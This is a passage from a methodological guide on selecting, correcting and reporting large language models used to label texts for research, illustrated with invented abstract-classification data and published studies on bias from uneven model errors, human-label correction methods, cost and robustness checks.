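Errors do the most damage when they are more common in one of the groups the researcher compares. Suppose the 200 abstracts in the invented example are split evenly between an older year and a newer one, with 20 safety papers from each. Suppose also that newer abstracts on other topics use words like "safe" and "aligned" more often, so Model B wrongly labels more of them as safety papers.

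| Invented data, Model B | 100 older abstracts | 100 newer abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | 20 | 20 |
| Safety papers found | 18 | 18 |
| False alarms | 8 | 16 |
| Share flagged | 26% | 34% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 82% |

B's overall accuracy is still 86%, but the share of papers it flags as safety papers rises by eight points when the true share has not changed. If the full collection has 5,000 abstracts from each year, the standard error of that rise is only 0.9 points. A larger collection would make the false finding look even more certain.

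A less accurate model could correctly show no rise. With a recall and a specificity of 0.80 in both years, it would be only 80% accurate, but it would flag 32% of abstracts each year. It would still get the share itself wrong, and it would understate any real rise.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns that even a model with 95% accuracy can bias an analysis if its errors are related to what the researcher is studying. If the items are split into two equal groups and all the errors fall in one, 10% of that group is mislabelled, which could create a false difference of up to ten points between the groups.

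Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated this problem with 10,000 patient records and a drug that raised the risk of a side effect. The true effect was 1.0 in the units of their regression. Labels that were 85% accurate, with random errors, gave an estimate of 0.62. Labels that were 94% accurate but missed side effects mostly in treated patients gave 0.37, and equally accurate labels that missed them mostly in untreated patients gave 1.43.

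They also reran two published studies with labels from eight models. One was a trial of a reading programme in American primary schools, in which human graders' scores had shown an effect of 0.44 on pupils' essays. The models' scores gave effects between 0.19 and 0.35. gpt-oss-120b agreed best with the human graders, but its scores gave a smaller effect than Gemma 3 27B's. Choosing the model with the best agreement would therefore have given a result further from the original than choosing Gemma.

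The other study tested whether Russian state television credits officials with good economic news more than it blames them for bad news. The original labels from crowd workers showed that it does. Some models reproduced this result, but two of the eight gave the opposite one. Pairs of labellers disagreed on 29% to 66% of the news items, so the definition of "attributed to officials" may have been too loose for any model to apply reliably.

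A team can look for uneven errors by scoring each candidate separately on the groups it plans to compare. A sample of 200 will reveal only large differences. In the invented data, one group has 8 false alarms out of 80 and the other has 16 out of 80. The p-value for that difference is about 0.08, so the team could easily dismiss a problem that ruins its main finding.

### Correcting an estimate with human labels

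A random set of human labels can remove this bias, even if nobody knows where the model goes wrong. The simplest version estimates the share of items in a category:

corrected share = model's share in the whole collection + (human share − model's share) in the labelled sample

In the newer year, B flagged 34% of the collection. On the labelled abstracts from that year, the coders flagged 20% and B flagged 34%, so subtracting the 14-point difference gives a corrected share of 20%. In the older year, B flagged 26% of the collection and the difference was 6 points, so the corrected share is also 20%.

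| Invented data | Older year | Newer year | Rise | Standard error of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's flags, uncorrected | 26% | 34% | 8 points | 0.9 points |
| 200 human labels alone | 20% | 20% | 0 | 5.7 points |
| B's flags, corrected | 20% | 20% | 0 | 5.1 points |

The false rise disappears, but the standard error is now almost six times as large. The precision of the corrected estimate depends mainly on how well 200 human labels can measure B's errors, and the thousands of unlabelled abstracts barely improve it. A real rise would have to be about ten points to be significant. B's labels still help a little, since an estimate from the human labels alone would have a larger standard error.

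Prediction-powered inference extends this idea to regressions and other analyses. It runs the analysis on the model's labels, uses the items with both kinds of label to estimate how far the model's errors shifted the result, and subtracts that shift.

Design-based supervised learning corrects the individual labels before the analysis. It predicts the human label *g* for each item from the model's label and the item's other features. If people have labelled the item, the method then adds a correction:

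adjusted label = *g* + (*y* − *g*)/π

where *y* is the human label and π is the chance that the item had of being chosen for human labelling. With 200 labels for 10,000 abstracts, π is 0.02. If *g* is 0.6 and the coder says "safety" (1), the adjusted label is 0.6 + 0.4/0.02, or 20.6. That makes no sense for a single abstract, but it stands in for the 49 others that nobody checked, and the average over many abstracts is right. The method works however biased the model is, provided that the team knows π for every item.

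Baumann and colleagues found that corrections like these reduce false positives but make real differences harder to detect. Mixing human labels with uncorrected model labels gave false differences in 30–38% of cases. Design-based supervised learning greatly reduced this rate. Confidence-driven inference, which has people label more of the items the model probably got wrong, lowered it to about 5%, the intended rate for a significance test. But the share of real differences that the analysis missed or reversed rose by as much as 60 percentage points compared with the uncorrected mixture. With 1,000 human labels, using only those labels gave the lowest overall risk on average, about 20%.

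Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, were more positive about combining the two kinds of label. On four datasets, design-based supervised learning and prediction-powered inference both gave estimates that were closer on average to the result from a fully human-labelled dataset than estimates from the human labels alone. Design-based supervised learning was usually the better of the two, but on a misinformation dataset it did worse than the human labels alone. Both methods became unstable with fewer than 200 human labels. The two studies disagree partly because Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues measured how far each estimate was from the fully human-labelled result, while Baumann and colleagues counted verdicts of "significant" or "not significant", which can change even when the estimate barely moves.

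Correction also makes the choice of model less important. The two models' uncorrected estimates of the share of safety papers in the whole invented collection were far apart, at 18% and 30%. An estimate from 200 human labels alone has a standard error of 2.8 points. Adding A's corrected labels lowers this to 2.4, and adding B's lowers it to 2.5.

The correction improves estimates but leaves individual labels unchanged, so it does not help a team that wants a list of items to read. It also requires human labels that the team did not use to revise the prompt, because the model will make fewer mistakes on the items used for revision than on the rest of the collection.

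### A rule for near ties

Often several candidates are too close for the labelled sample to separate. A team can decide in advance how it will choose in that case:

1. Drop every model that falls below a required level on the score that matters, or that breaks a fixed condition such as keeping the texts on the team's own computers.
2. Take the top scorer of those that remain, together with every model that the paired comparison cannot distinguish from it.
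3. Choose within that group by cost, speed, stable versions or open weights, in an order written down beforehand.

If the team requires a recall of at least 0.85, B passes and A fails. But the sample has only 40 safety papers, so the 95% interval for B's recall is wide, from 0.77 to 0.96. The team therefore has to say in advance whether the measured recall or the lower end of the interval must reach 0.85. With so few safety papers, almost no model would meet the lower-end requirement.

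In a small sample, the second step keeps nearly every model. If the team required only 80% accuracy, all five invented models would pass, and the sample could not distinguish any of them from A. The cheapest might be E, which is four points behind A. If A and E disagreed on 24 abstracts, the interval for A's lead would extend to almost nine points. If that is more than the largest loss the team would accept (its equivalence margin), the team should label more of the abstracts on which A and E disagree before choosing E.

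A team has to rank its criteria before it sees the scores, and choose its model before it runs the main analysis. Baumann and colleagues found that for 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one of their combinations of model and prompt produced a significant difference. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 70%. A team that runs its analysis with several tied models and then picks one can get almost any finding it wants, perhaps without meaning to.

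### Cost, speed and stable versions

*Optimal large language models to screen citations for systematic reviews* (Oami, Okada and Nakada, 2025) recorded cost, time and consistency as well as accuracy. Four models from 2024 screened 16,669 citations for five questions in Japan's sepsis guidelines. Human reviewers had kept 41 of them after reading the full papers.

| Model | Relevant studies found, of 41 | Specificity | Minutes per 100 citations | Fee per 100 citations | Consistency across three runs |
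|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 0.97 | 0.93 | $0.40 | 98.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39 | 0.93 | 1.20 | none | 98.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 41 | 0.85 | 1.53 | $0.28 | 97.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41 | 0.80 | 3.25 | $0.39 | 95.9% |

(Oami and colleagues report a sensitivity of 0.94 for the two models that found everything, because they pooled the five questions with a method that pulls perfect scores down.)

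A sensible cost comparison includes the human work each model leaves, which matters much more here than the fees. Screening everything would cost about $67 with GPT-4o and $47 with Gemini. But Gemini would wrongly keep about 2,000 more citations, and a person would need 33 hours to reject them at a minute each. Gemini also found four studies that GPT-4o missed, while GPT-4o found none that Gemini missed. That difference is not statistically significant (exact p = 0.125), but a guideline committee might well pay for 33 hours of reading to avoid losing four studies out of 41.

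Speed mattered even less. Claude would need about nine hours for the whole set and GPT-4o under three, and a team can shorten both times by sending several requests at once. Llama was free to use in this test, but a team that runs it on its own or rented hardware has to pay for that hardware.

Fees matter more for very large collections. At the prices Ibrahim and Zaki recorded, labelling a million items would cost about $7,000 more with Claude Fable 5.1 than with Gemini 3.8 Flash. A team can also save money without switching models. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) classified 69,290 conference papers by running a short prompt on all of them and a detailed prompt of about 4,100 words on only the 12% that passed. This cost about 81% less than running the detailed prompt on everything. Papers that the short prompt wrongly drops never reach the detailed prompt, so Silva and Oduro told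 the model to keep a paper when unsure.

Confidentiality can decide the choice before any of these considerations apply. If the texts are medical notes or interviews whose subjects did not agree to outside processing, the team may be allowed to use only a model that runs on its own computers.

Open weights also make it easier for others to repeat the work, because a team can store the exact model file, while a company can change or retire a model it hosts. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* focuses on open and locally run models. Yang and Wang used downloaded models for all their annotations, set the temperature to zero and followed the inference software's instructions for reproducible output. If the best open model is nearly tied with a hosted one, it is usually the better choice for published research, unless the team lacks the hardware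 to run it.

### One model or a vote

A team with several good candidates could also run three of them and take the majority label. If three models were each 86% accurate and their errors were unrelated, the vote would be almost 95% accurate, by the same calculation as for three human coders. Real models share many of their mistakes, so the gain is smaller. In the invented example, A and B give the same label on 176 of the 200 abstracts, and that label is wrong on 14 of them. A third model would be outvoted on those 176, so it would decide only the 24 abstracts on which A and B differ. The vote could therefore label at most 186 abstracts correctly, or 93%. A alone labels 176 correctly, so the vote beats it only if the third model is right on at least 15 of the 24. These are borderline abstracts, so a model with about 85% accuracy overall might not manage that.

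If all three models made exactly the same errors, the vote would give the same labels as a single model at three times the price. A weaker third model can also make the vote worse than the best model alone.

Other ways of combining models shift the balance between misses and false alarms. Oami and colleagues tried keeping a citation if either of two models included it, this time judging the results against human decisions on titles and abstracts. On one of the five questions, Claude and Gemini together found 99% of the relevant citations but rejected only 70% of the irrelevant ones. Over all five questions, Claude alone had rejected 81% and Gemini 86%. This rule would gain nothing in the invented data. B flags every abstract that A flags, so keeping those flagged by either model gives B's labels, and keeping only those flagged by both gives A's.

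Disagreement between two models is often more useful for choosing which items people should label. If people labelled the 12% of abstracts on which A and B differ, the combined labels would be right on 186 of the 200, leaving the 14 errors that both models make. In a collection of 10,000, people would need to label about 1,200 abstracts to raise accuracy from A's 88% to 93%.

A single model is a reasonable default, since it is cheaper, easier to document and easier to rerun than a vote among several models. A team that wants to try a vote can add it to the comparison as another candidate, apply the same correction for picking the top scorer, and use it only if it clearly beats the best single model.

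### Rerunning the analysis with a second model

After choosing a model, the team can repeat the analysis with another one, preferably from a different company. Suppose the team uses Model B to count safety papers and finds that their share rose from 26% to 34%. It then repeats the count with Model A, whose errors are equally common in both years, and finds a share of 18% in each year. The rise therefore depends on the model, and the team should check further before reporting it as a finding.

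Checking the abstracts on which the two models disagree can show which count is wrong. In the labelled sample, A and B disagree on 8 of the older abstracts and 16 of the newer ones. B is wrong on 3 of the 8 and 11 of the 16, so its extra flags in the newer year are mostly false alarms. In a real project, the team could have people label a random sample of the disagreements from each year, or use human labels to correct both counts.

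Silva and Oduro ran a check of this kind. They used DeepSeek models to count papers on AI safety and AI ethics at ten conferences from 2020 to 2025. They then used Gemma 4, an open model from Google, to relabel samples of 400 and 454 papers with the same prompts, and weighted the results to represent the whole collection.

| Label | Agreement between the two models | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
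| Paper is about ethics or safety | 98% | 0.89 |
| That concern is a main goal of the paper | 85% | 0.46 |
| Abstract mentions harm to people | 85% | 0.70 |

With Gemma's labels, 12.5% of papers would have passed the first screen instead of 12.1%. The models agreed less on whether ethics or safety was a main goal, the label that decided whether a paper entered the final count. One of the study's authors labelled the 131 disagreements in the sample and agreed with the DeepSeek models in 96 (73%). On the first screen, though, the author agreed with them in only 12 of 30 cases.

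Given this much disagreement, some of the study's findings are more reliable than others. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, and a moderately unreliable label could hardly produce a rise that large. Safety also overtook ethics in 2025, but only by 1,282 papers to 1,213, and a second model that was slightly stricter about safety papers could reverse that order. Silva and Oduro reran samples rather than each year's full count, so their check cannot rule this out. As they acknowledge, it also misses papers that both models mislabel in the same way.

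The definition of safety affected the results more than the choice of model did. Roytburg and Miller's earlier classification counted robustness and explainability as safety, and only 27% of its safety papers fell into the safety class in Silva and Oduro's screen. By comparison, DeepSeek and Gemma agreed on the class of 95% of papers. A team whose results differ from another study's should compare the codebooks before blaming the model.

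*Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani, 2026) found much more variation between models on a vaguer task. The researchers, from Japan's AI Safety Institute, had five open models compare the research agenda of the institute's British counterpart with nine other policy documents. The models rated each pair's similarity on 15 activities, from 0 (mostly different) to 5 (nearly identical). The ratings depended substantially on the model, especially for the activity of labelling AI-generated content, even though every model had the same prompt, settings and list of activities extracted from the documents.

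Three experts rated two of the pairs. On average, the models' ratings differed from theirs by one to two points. This gap varied more between models (0.4 to 0.7 points for a given expert) than between experts (about 0.3 points for a given model). The experts read model-written summaries before rating, which may have made them agree more. Semitsu and colleagues recommend combining several models or taking a majority vote, but they did not test whether this would bring the ratings closer to the experts'. Their prompt gave no detailed instructions or examples for the scale, and adding these might help more than adding models.

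Yang and Wang recommend repeating the main analysis with several strong but different models as a routine robustness check. This takes little extra work once the pipeline exists. If the finding holds, it is less likely to be due to one model's quirks, although all the models may still share a mistake. If it does not hold, the team should publish both results.

### What to report

Many researchers now use language models for annotation without checking them closely. Baumann and colleagues reviewed 93 papers that tested the method or gave advice on it. Of the 85 that recommended it, 48 did not address how to validate the model.

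A report should list every configuration the team tried, including the ones it rejected. Readers need to know how many there were to judge how much luck may have raised the top score. They also need the prompts, the settings, the rule for handling unreadable answers, and how many of these each model gave. Baumann and colleagues advise publicly registering the models, prompts and selection rule before the analysis, then reporting the results from every registered configuration.

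For each comparison that influenced the choice, the report should give the number of items that each model alone got right and an interval for the gap between the models. In the invented example, the team would write that A was right on 176 of 200 abstracts and B on 172, with 14 that only A got right and 10 that only B did. It would also report that the 95% interval for A's lead ran from −2.8 to +6.8 points. If the team chose B, it would add that it had required a recall of 0.85 and say when it set that requirement.

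The report should also give each model's exact version, its host and the dates of every run. Oami and colleagues report that three of their models screened the citations in June and July 2024 and Llama in January 2025. Llama, released in December 2024, was the newest of the four, so its training data could include more of the published material on the topic.

The most useful supplement is a table with one row for each labelled item, showing the reference label and every configuration's answer. Other researchers can use it to recompute the discordant counts, try a different score, or add a newer model without relabelling anything. If the texts are confidential, the team can often publish the table without the texts.
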